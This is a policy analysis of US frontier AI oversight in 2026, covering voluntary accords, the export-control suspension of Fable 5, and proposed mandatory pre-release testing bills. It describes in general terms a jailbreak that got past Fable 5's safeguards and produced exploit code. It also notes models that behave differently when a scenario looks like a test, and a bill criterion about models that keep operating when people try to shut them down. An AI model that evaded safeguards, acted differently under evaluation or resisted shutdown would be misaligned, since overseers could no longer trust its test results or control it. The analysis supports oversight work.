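On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" and describes a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also mentions oversight by company boards. Microsoft, which has a testing agreement with CAISI, did not sign.

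The accord, which Trump described as "morally binding," is voluntary, and no court could enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and the administration's displeasure.

On 3 December, officials met the signatories to set dates for more specific promises. By then the list named SpaceX in place of xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The companies will also announce by then a process for controls that keep their models from getting into digital systems "in unexpected ways". The Brazilian newspaper Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) reports that the planned controls also cover cyber and biological security, and that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

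The companies are to have minimum standards for these controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have an independent committee of each board meet by then to review compliance.

The order of these dates is a little odd, because a company will hire its auditor a month before it must have the minimum standards in place. The signatories themselves stressed that standards for such audits still need development. Until audit standards exist, the auditor, whom the company chooses, can do little more than check the company against its own rules.

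The promise about unexpected access covers what a model does on its own. It wouldn't do much to stop a customer who deliberately uses a model to break into a hospital. For that, the accord depends on the broader cybersecurity controls, whose content the companies haven't yet announced.

Nobody can judge compliance yet, because the first deadline is at the end of December. If the companies publish what they have done, the new Congress will have some early evidence when it meets in January.

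### Pledges that companies can rewrite

Companies also make promises without the White House's involvement. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling increasingly capable models, used to include a pledge to pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company had weakened this pledge in February and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

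The company needed nobody's permission to loosen its written promise. Yet it held back Mythos Preview from general release less than two months later, when no federal law required it to. Voluntary pledges can still have value, but they leave the company to decide whether to keep a promise when doing so becomes expensive.

The revised pledge also shows how competition weakens voluntary commitments. A developer that pauses alone loses customers, and the danger may remain if a rival releases a similar model anyway. A statute could impose the same duty on all American developers, so that none would lose ground to another by complying, though it would do much less about foreign competitors.

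In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded evaluators, outside examiners who would work inside AI companies, and committed Anthropic to admitting them without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see how a company uses a model before release. Still, a promise to admit them is weaker evidence than a delayed product, and either company could later restrict what evaluators can see.

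### The case for consent

Voluntary oversight can be set up and revised faster than legislation. The administration went from a signed order to a finished framework in 60 days, while Altman says he had expected Congress to set basic rules after he testified in 2023. He attributes the delay partly to how quickly the technology changes. Officials can revise a voluntary test when a new kind of model appears, without asking Congress to amend a definition.

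When companies cooperate voluntarily, the government also gains knowledge it mostly lacks, such as how developers trained a model and where it tends to fail. Rajeev Gupta, co-founder of the insurance company Cowbell, told Infosecurity Magazine that the government "simply isn't equipped" to oversee frontier models alone. If he is right, a law requiring companies to submit their models wouldn't be enough, because officials would still need the companies' help to examine the models well.

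Diana Kelley, the security chief at Noma Security, pointed to coordinated disclosure as an example of cooperation that works. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and gives it time to prepare a patch. Kelley said the practice matured once organizations added clear places to send reports, timelines, and safe-harbor terms, which protect researchers who act in good faith from legal trouble. Her example supports only voluntary schemes with more structure than the June framework is known to have.

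The main objection is that a developer can decline. Careful companies are the most likely to volunteer, so a voluntary scheme may miss the developers that most need review. Neither the June order nor the accord sets a penalty for declining to take part or for breaking a promise. The Congressional Research Service adds that the criteria could be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks.

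The government can still pressure a company informally, as the GPT-5.6 case suggests, and this may work better than a small fine. But a company can't know in advance what will trigger the pressure, and a request it has officially agreed to is hard to challenge in court. This is why both people who want firmer rules and people who want the government to stay out are dissatisfied with the word "voluntary".

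### What Congress could add

Congress could make the scheme more durable while keeping participation voluntary. A statute could establish CAISI permanently, designate the agency that runs the reviews, and set rules for confidentiality and the length of access. A new president couldn't then abolish the arrangement by executive order. The statute could also require a public summary of each review and a classified report to the relevant committees, so that members would know the test results.

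Congress usually authorizes a program in one law and funds it in another, so even the draft bill that would authorize $100 million a year for CAISI wouldn't guarantee the agency any of it. Funding may matter more than the legal text for a voluntary scheme, because companies have less reason to cooperate with an examiner that is slow or can't keep their secrets.

A firmer option is to attach benefits to participation. Infosecurity Magazine suggests that the framework's force will depend on whether Congress ties the review to procurement or export rules. For example, Congress could forbid agencies from buying a frontier model whose developer had skipped the review. A developer could still refuse, but would lose federal customers. This would be a strong incentive for companies that want government contracts but a weak one for others, including most foreign developers of open-weight models.

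Congress could also penalize AI developers that break their safety commitments. The Federal Trade Commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, and knowingly lying to a federal agency about something important is generally a crime. But neither rule stops a company from openly withdrawing a commitment, as Anthropic did. A new statute could require developers to file their safety commitments with an agency and give notice before weakening them, and could fine developers that violate commitments still in force.

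Used alone, a penalty for breaking voluntary commitments could backfire, because the easiest way for a company to avoid a fine would be to promise less. Congress could prevent this by setting a minimum that every frontier developer must promise, but then the scheme would no longer be voluntary.

A statute could also limit what the government does in these voluntary arrangements. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever the government tries to restrict a model. For requests like the one about GPT-5.6, this could mean requiring officials to put the request in writing, give a reason and tell Congress. Companies could still agree within a day when the danger was real, and Congress would have a record of what the government had asked companies to do.

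## Old statutes applied to AI models: the Defense Production Act and export controls

In June 2026 a letter from the Commerce Department, based on a 2018 export statute, led Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide. In 2023 the Biden administration had used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers report on the models they were training. Congress wrote neither law with frontier models in mind, but the two cases show how much a president can compel developers to do without new legislation.

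### The reporting duty of 2023

President Biden used the Defense Production Act as the basis for the reporting duty in Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023. *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes the Defense Production Act as a broad set of powers to influence domestic industry for national defense. The best-known power lets the president make companies accept federal contracts and fill them before other orders. The reporting duty relied on a less familiar power to collect information about the country's industrial base. Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, lists this power under the Act's general provisions.

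The duty applied to companies developing, or planning to develop, what the order called dual-use foundation models. Until Commerce wrote a fuller definition, that meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. The companies had to report their training plans, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model do harm. Those results had to include tests of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities and write exploits. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report.

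Officials would have learned about a model like Mythos Preview from this kind of report before its developer announced it, but the report would not have given them the power to stop the release.

In September 2024 Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, proposed a regulation that would have required companies to file the reports every quarter and to include training they planned for the following six months. BIS never finalized it. The reporting duty ended less than 15 months after it began, when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The FRONTIER Act uses the same main threshold as the order.

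A president could bring the duty back only while the Defense Production Act is in force, which is not guaranteed. Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, as happened on 30 September 2025, according to *Defense Production Act Lapse*, an alert from the law firm Haynes Boone. In November, Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*, 2025). The annual defense bill then extended it to 30 September 2026 (Congressional Research Service, February update).

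The next extension was shorter still. A draft dated 2 August, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), moved the expiry to 11 December 2026. President Trump signed the stopgap funding law on 2 September, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* lists several extensions that match the draft, though it doesn't mention this one. So as of early December, the Act probably has about a week left unless Congress acts again. The power to collect information would expire with it, although a few other sections are permanent.

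A House bill would renew the Act until September 2031. A committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but it had no Senate counterpart by mid-August. The bill would also limit the priority-contract power to declared emergencies, whereas current law leaves more to the president's judgment. That power is poorly suited to stopping a dangerous release. Its purpose is to get the government what it needs for defense, so the government might use it to secure access to a model or to computing power, but using it to keep a model from everyone else would stretch that purpose.

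### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, a less restricted version, to trusted partners. Amazon researchers then found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The finding reached the administration through Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026).

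Accounts of what happened next differ. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays his account, in which the administration turned to export controls reluctantly, as a last resort against a company that had put its product before safety. Anthropic called the affair a misunderstanding.

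The letter arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday, 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. The order took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. It allowed Americans to keep using the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone within hours.

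Commerce didn't publish the letter, but a US official confirmed that the department had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Customers couldn't read the order that had cut off their access to the models until Bloomberg obtained and published the text on 16 June, four days later.

### How serious the bypass was

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one kind of answer, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of dangerous answers. Sacks said the Amazon finding enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix its flaws.

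Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (30 June 2026) reports the company's own tests of the finding. Several weaker models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code that demonstrated an exploit. Every model Anthropic tested could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small, cheap models.

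If those results are right, the order withheld from foreigners something they could get from a Chinese company. But the results are Anthropic's own and cover only the examples in Amazon's report, so they don't rule out that someone could have extended the method to more dangerous tasks. Anthropic's first statement, on 12 June, also mentioned minor, previously known vulnerabilities but not the exploit code, which it mentioned only in its second. The government, for its part, hasn't published any evidence that the bypass gave access to abilities only Fable 5 had. The public record favors Anthropic's argument, but it comes mostly from Anthropic.

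### The easing and the lifting

On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick partly relaxed the order. His new letter, which Reddie quotes, dropped the Mythos 5 license requirement for entities named in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Mythos 5 was the more dangerous version, but it came back first because it went only to vetted organizations, while Fable 5 remained unavailable. OpenAI's Sam Altman, whose company's GPT-5.6 was restricted at the time, wrote that he didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", CNA reported.

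Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". The word "approve" is odd because the administration's executive order, issued four weeks earlier, had disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

In return, according to Lutnick's letter as quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks in the models, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to work with it on protocols, standards and releases. The last promise also covers future models, so the order left the government with a say in more than the two models it addressed.

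Anthropic published its own, more detailed list. The company will give officials earlier access to models that advance national security capabilities, and to their safeguards, so they can test both before a broad release. It will also notify them of significant jailbreaks and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects harmful requests, which it says blocks the reported method more than 99% of the time. CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and, Anthropic says, found them extraordinarily strong. The new classifier also blocks more harmless coding requests than before.

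The order therefore quickly produced concrete changes. It is harder to say whether they made anyone safer, because, according to Anthropic's evidence, half a dozen other models that nobody restricted could produce the blocked behavior.

### How export law reached a chatbot

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of "dual-use" items, which have both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These cover physical goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item, so emailing a controlled design abroad counts as an export.

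Normally BIS publishes a list of controlled items, and exporters check it to see whether a product needs a license. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule added the weights of some advanced models to that list, but in May 2025 Trump's BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. Commerce then had no list entry to enforce and needed another way to control exports of model weights.

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a license for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement starts immediately, with no draft or public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers. No earlier letter had covered every foreign national in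 the world.

The authorities Commerce cited don't fit the letter well. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of them concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. But the letter covered Canadians and Germans too, and didn't specify which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. Commerce also cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems to fit better.

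To cover foreigners living in the United States, Commerce relied on the "deemed exports" rule. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil, the regulations treat this as an export to that person's home country. The rule doesn't apply to citizens or lawful permanent residents. It makes sense for a laboratory where a visiting engineer can study secret designs and carry the knowledge home. The main legal dispute is whether it also makes sense for someone typing questions into Fable 5.

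### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Rozenshtein separates three things that the government might be controlling: the weights, the model's answers, and access to the running model.

Export controls apply most easily to the weights, because they are the technology itself. If Anthropic sent them to a server in another country, that would be an export in the ordinary sense. But customers never receive the weights, so a control on them alone would have applied only to the foreign employees who work with them directly, some of whom may have been needed to repair the safeguards.

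A model's answers are a more promising basis. If Fable 5 tells a user how to build an intrusion tool that the regulations already control, the answer may be controlled "technology", and the user has received it. But under this theory, the government should object to particular answers. The letter instead required a license for the models as a whole, even for a foreign lawyer who used Fable 5 to summarize contracts. To justify that, Commerce would have to show that the safeguards were too weak to separate the dangerous answers from the rest, which the two sides disputed.

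The broadest claim is that using the model counts as an export, regardless of its answers. Commerce's best argument for this is probably based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of extracting its models' capabilities this way. If enough access lets a rival copy much of what the model can do, access resembles a transfer of technology.

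Harvard Law Review finds this argument weak. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Similarly, the deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, the version a computer runs, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct source code from object code. If that possibility doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's replies a release.

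In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export jurisdiction to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. Rozenshtein reads this as a sign that existing law doesn't clearly cover such use, but the sign isn't conclusive, because legislators sometimes write a bill to confirm a power that an agency already claims.

The practical case for the order is easier to make than the legal one. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export attorney Dilyn Loveless describes the government's reasoning that if officials believe a jailbreak could give foreigners cyber capabilities, the cautious course is to stop access first and settle the technical facts afterward. Reddie adds that the capability crosses borders even when the weights stay in place. If a model really could help someone shut down a power grid, few people would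 want Commerce to wait for a public comment period before acting.

But nationality is a poor guide to which users are dangerous. The letter's terms would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5 while barring a Canadian hospital's security team. The order stopped domestic misuse only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were American, so it cut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises companies to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Once developers have such checks, every American user would keep access under a similar letter.

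Commerce's power over exported weights looks solid, and its power over particular answers is arguable. Its power over all foreign access to a hosted service, which it used in June, has the weakest support of the three.

### Why no court decided the question

The 2018 act exempts Commerce's work under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to take public comments and lets people challenge arbitrary decisions in court. So a company can't challenge an export order just for being unreasonable or based on thin evidence. It can still claim that the order violates the Constitution or goes beyond anything the statute allows, but those claims are harder to win.

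Anthropic complied and didn't sue before the controls ended, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued in Washington on 23 June. Legion is an American company that builds software for lawyers and employs Canadian nationals as developers in Canada. The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reports that Legion called the harm "immediate, irreparable and existential". Legion argued that the order exceeded the export statute, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

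The controls ended a week later and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane. This may happen again, because an order that lasts 18 days can seriously harm a company and still end before a judge rules on it, which leaves Commerce free to issue another on the same theory.

Members of Congress questioned BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler about the letter at a House Foreign Affairs Committee hearing, which S&P Global (2026) covered in July. Kessler said the letter had not gone through interagency review and hadn't needed to. Ordinary license applications also go to the State, Defense and Energy departments. He said the government based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call from Amazon, and named CAISI as the office that does such assessments.

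Representative Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next company cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the path in the June executive order. He was saying fairly plainly that the export power backs up the voluntary review.

Some observers suspected that the government had singled out Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labeled a supply chain risk earlier in the year. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added to the suspicion by publicly celebrating the order. But two weeks later, OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so officials' concern wasn't limited to one company. Because the government hasn't published a standard, outsiders can't check whether it treated the two companies alike.

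### What Congress could do with the export power

If Congress left the law unchanged, the government would keep a tool that works within hours, but it would still be unclear whether the tool is lawful. That doubt hardly mattered in June because both sides wanted a quick settlement. A developer with less to lose might refuse to comply and go to court, and the government could find out during a real emergency that it lacked the power.

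The Remote Access Security Act would remove much of that doubt and, as Rozenshtein describes it, extend the government's reach. But it would not settle how dangerous a model must be before Commerce can act. Representative Gregory Meeks complained at the hearing that major policy now comes in private letters to individual companies. Widening Commerce's jurisdiction without setting a danger threshold would make that easier.

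Congress could instead keep the power and attach conditions. The most useful condition would be a test of how much a jailbreak adds to what people can already do. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others that scores jailbreaks on this, and on how many kinds of attack they help with, how much skill they take to use, and how easily others could find them. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first measure. Because the companies that would face the orders are writing this scale, Congress should have CAISI or another public body set its own. The four measures are still sensible, and the letter of 12 June did not cover any of them.

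Congress could require written reasons and notice to its members, as with informal requests to companies, and give each order an expiry date. A judge with access to classified evidence could review the order within days while it stayed in force. The government could then still act with the speed that Loveless defends, and the judge would later settle the facts, which in June were settled in private negotiation. Kessler told the committee that he didn't think more regulation "equates to more national security". He may be right about regulation in general, but an order that a court has upheld is more useful to the government than one widely suspected of being unlawful.

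The remaining option is a separate power over dangerous models that applies regardless of nationality. Dario Amodei proposed one in an essay days before the letter arrived. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his proposal, which would let the government block a model if a third-party assessment found unacceptable risks in any of four areas, including cybersecurity. It would also protect against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. A law like this would fit the problem much better, since Americans can misuse a model as easily as anyone else.

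If Congress created a careful new procedure but left the export statute untouched, officials could skip the procedure and send another letter. The new law should therefore keep export controls on the transfer of model weights abroad, but require any order against a hosted service to go through the new procedure.

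## Mandatory testing before release, from review to prohibition

Under the June order, a developer can decline to show the government its new model. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. It would require a developer to give the NSA access to a powerful model before releasing it, and generally to follow the NSA's recommendations. Gottheimer responded to the June order in *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Executive Order* (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, 2026). He credited "good actors" with working with the government after Mythos, but warned that "we cannot trust that that will always be the norm."

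Other members have proposed both weaker and much stronger duties. All of these bills depend on someone being able to tell what a model can do, which is difficult.

### One model's path through the American AI Security Act

The Commerce Department would write the regulations for "covered foundation models" in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials, according to MeriTalk. A threshold based on computing power would miss small models, as the FRONTIER Act's does. If the threshold is based on skill instead, a developer may not know whether the law covers its model until the model is nearly finished.

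If the act had been in force in early 2026 and had covered Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic would have given the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. Reviewers would have looked for capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

The NSA would have had 30 days for this review, and New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* reports that it could extend the review once, by another 30. To be sure of announcing Mythos Preview with its partners on 7 April, Anthropic would have had to submit it by 6 February. But some partners were already using it weeks earlier. If giving a model to a few dozen chosen organizations counts as deployment, the deadline would have fallen in January. Otherwise, the NSA might never have reviewed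 the model, because Anthropic had no plan to release it generally. The regulations would need to settle this, since the most dangerous models now tend to go to selected partners first.

At the end of the review, the NSA would make recommendations, which the developer would generally have to carry out before deploying the model. For a model like Mythos Preview, the NSA might ask for a better classifier, or for more time to patch the flaws the model had found. It might also conclude that no safeguard was good enough. If it could then recommend against any release, it would have the veto that the June order disclaims. Congress should say whether the NSA may make such a recommendation, and let the developer challenge it in court.

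The bill lets a developer deploy its model if officials don't complete the required process in time. Federal merger law has a similar rule. Companies planning a large merger notify the government, wait 30 days, and can usually go ahead unless officials ask for more information. Such a deadline makes it harder for an agency to block a product by ignoring it. But an overworked NSA could let dangerous models through, and a developer could improve its chances by submitting at a busy time or answering questions slowly. Pausing the clock while a developer withholds information would keep it from benefiting from slow answers.

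The duty applies again when a developer deploys a model after a "substantial modification." This provision should cover changes like the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which completed AISI's simulated attack twice as often as the first. But developers update their models constantly, and reviewing every update would overwhelm the NSA. A workable rule would require developers to rerun a short set of tests after each update and return to the NSA only if the results had clearly changed.

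### Warner's lighter design

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia, the vice chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, would require access but leave the decision to release with the company. Two of his bills have similar names. The SAFE AI Act, which Crowell & Moring describe as a NIST-led process for testing AI models, concerns sexual images of children and intimate images made without consent, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda Focused on Responsible Innovation* (2026). His bill on frontier models is the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026).

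This bill also involves NIST, which would host an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board with members from NIST, the Commerce Department, CISA, the NSA, the Treasury and outside government. The board would develop the evaluations that determine which capabilities pose a serious risk. The law would then cover any model that "exhibits or could be modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks involving those capabilities. Including models that could be modified is useful for regulating open-weight models, which users can retrain after release. It could also bring in a great many ordinary coding models, so the bill lets a developer contest the need to register.

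A developer would have to give the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center a covered model's weights, and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before introducing the model into commerce. The NSA would share guidance, which the developer could ignore. The law firm King & Spalding calls this "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime" in *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026). The firm also points out that developers could release a model before the NSA finishes testing it, and that the bill has no procedure for disputed results.

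A developer that failed to give access would have seven days to withdraw the model and submit it, after which it would pay at least $100,000 a day. The minimum comes to $36.5 million a year, which a large developer might accept as a cost of doing business.

The most valuable part of Warner's bill may be its test-bed, a secure facility where companies that run critical infrastructure could try a frontier model against their own systems before its public release. Anthropic did something like this privately with Project Glasswing, but under the bill an electric utility could test a model without being on a developer's list of partners. However, the bill directs the NSA to draw on resources provided under President Biden's 2023 AI order, which President Trump revoked, so the facility may have less computing power than the drafters assumed.

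In an August letter, Warner and four other Democratic senators had complained about "ad hoc, case-by-case regulation" of frontier models (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). His bill would make the government's access regular, but it wouldn't require officials to treat similar results alike, because it gives them no decision to make.

### Two stricter designs

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025, months before Mythos Preview. It would create a testing program in the Energy Department and forbid developers to deploy an advanced AI system unless they take part. The bill defines an advanced system as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. On request, a developer would have to hand over its code, training data and weights. Violators would pay at least $1 million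 a day, ten times Warner's minimum.

The Energy Department runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons, so it has large computers and long experience handling secrets. It is a natural place to test whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, but a less obvious place to test a model's hacking ability, because the NSA knows more about hacking.

The bill requires developers to take part in testing, but their models don't have to pass. A developer that cooperated could still release a model after an alarming report, whereas Gottheimer's bill would generally require it to make the recommended changes first. Hawley and Blumenthal intended the program partly to gather evidence. The Energy Secretary would use the results to propose a permanent oversight system to Congress, and the program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

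The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit some models outright. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes it as a permanent ban on developing and deploying superintelligence. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence as systems that "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities," or that are capable enough to dominate humans. Crowell & Moring lists more specific criteria, including the ability to speed up AI research, keep operating when a person tries to shut the system down, and get into secured systems without authorization.

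The ban's scope depends on whether a model has to meet all of these criteria or only one. If unauthorized access is enough, the ban would probably cover models that companies already sell, since GPT-5.5 completed AISI's simulated attack in April. If a model must meet every criterion, the ban might not cover any models yet, and a model that was excellent at hacking but ordinary in other ways would remain legal.

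Another problem with using unauthorized access as a criterion is that defenders need the same skill. Hospitals and banks hire security firms to break into their networks and report the weaknesses. Only permission separates this work from a crime, so no developer can build a model that is capable of authorized break-ins but not unauthorized ones.

A prohibition also needs tests to determine whether a model meets the definition. But testers can examine a model only once it exists, and under a ban on development, the developer of a prohibited model has already broken the law by then. To comply, developers would have to predict a model's abilities before training it, which is hard when hacking skill develops as a byproduct of coding skill.

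Representative Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders and Casar bill, reportedly plans a narrower one. Until federal safeguards exist, it would prohibit models that can improve themselves, but hacking ability alone would not be grounds for prohibition. It would also impose criminal penalties on employees who deploy unauthorized systems.

| Bill | Who examines the model | What a bad result does |
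|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Development Act (Warner) | The NSA, with criteria from a board at NIST | The developer gets advice and may release the model anyway |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (Hawley, Blumenthal) | The Energy Department | Release stays legal if the developer took part |
| American AI Security Act (Gottheimer, Lawler) | The NSA | Release generally waits until the developer carries out the recommendations |
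| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Unclear, though the bill calls for a new federal agency | Release is illegal if the model meets the definition |

### What a test can show

Success on a test is strong evidence that a model has a capability. When Mythos Preview took over AISI's simulated network, it showed that it could do so under those conditions. Testers still have to check how a model succeeded, since GLM-5.3 found many of Irregular's planted flaws by drawing on code it had memorized.

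A failure is much weaker evidence, partly because a capable model can fail by chance. Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack once in ten attempts. A model with a true success rate of 10% will fail ten attempts in a row about 35% of the time (0.9^10). Another ten attempts could easily have produced no success, and an official might have read that as a clean result. Ten straight failures rule out only success rates above about 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

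An attacker may need only one success. To rule out a success rate above 1%, testers would need about 300 failures in a row. A full attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 cost $85, so 300 would cost about $25,000, which the NSA could easily afford. But those attempts would cover only one simulated network. The agency would need to repeat the tests for industrial equipment, cloud services, phones and every other kind of target it cared about.

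More attempts don't help if the testers use the model badly. A model may fail because they gave it too few tokens, poor instructions or the wrong software tools, and a more patient attacker could later succeed. Models can also behave differently when the situation looks like a test. In 2025 Anthropic reported that its Claude Sonnet 4.5 model had sometimes produced text during safety tests saying that the scenario looked artificial. This makes a harmless result harder to trust, though it doesn't show that the model hid any hacking ability. In an honest report, the NSA would describe how hard it had tried and what it had failed to find, and would not call the model safe.

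Officials need to test a model's safeguards as well as its raw ability. Whether Claude Fable 5 was fit for public release depended on how well its safeguards worked, which a test of raw ability couldn't have measured. Amazon's researchers got around some of them within three days. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, said that AISI's testers had found a universal jailbreak in every system they had examined, although some took far more work than others. Officials should therefore expect to break the safeguards eventually, and should measure how long that takes, how much skill it needs, and what the attacker gains.

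Testing a model's raw ability still matters for a closed model, because it shows what a thief would get by stealing the weights. For an open-weight model, raw ability is nearly all that matters, because users can strip out the safeguards. To measure it well, testers need either a version that doesn't refuse requests or the weights, which let them retrain the model themselves. Warner's bill gives the NSA the weights, which is stronger access than a developer's ordinary service provides.

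Test results also go out of date. A model can become more dangerous without any change to its weights if the developer loosens a filter, lets it work for longer, or connects it to better tools. The provision on substantial modifications should therefore cover the whole product, including its safeguards and tools.

### Who should run the tests

Gottheimer chose the NSA because it knows the most about hacking and already handles secrets. Its staff can compare a model's exploits with what foreign intelligence services are doing, which a civilian tester mostly can't. But the NSA has a conflict of interest. It breaks into foreign systems, and a flaw that a model finds during a review could help it do that until someone fixes the flaw. The NSA once kept an exploit called EternalBlue, which used a flaw in Windows, and the exploit later leaked. In 2017 attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which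 disrupted British hospitals. A law that gives the NSA early access to every strong model should also require it to report the flaws it finds through that access to the companies that can fix them.

The civilian alternative has a longer legislative history. A 2024 Senate bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, would have put the job in the Commerce Department. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CAISI to lead the work on mandatory requirements and Congress to create a permanent enforcement office in Commerce, according to Index.vn's *Americans for Responsible Innovation urges US to vet AI models*. The requirements would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models, among others.

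Recent House drafts are more cautious. A June text from the House Science Committee (2026) proposed voluntary agreements for evaluating frontier systems. The Great American AI Act, a draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, would give CAISI a legal basis and the job of evaluating AI systems, but its standards would be voluntary, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

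A civilian agency can explain its decisions in public and has no reason to keep the flaws it finds secret. It has less experience with real attacks, though CAISI's test of Kimi K3 with AISI was careful work. Splitting the job seems better than choosing one agency: CAISI could run the review, publish a summary and answer to Congress, while the NSA could supply classified tests and people to run them. Warner's board at NIST is a partial version of this, although his bill sends the model only to the NSA.

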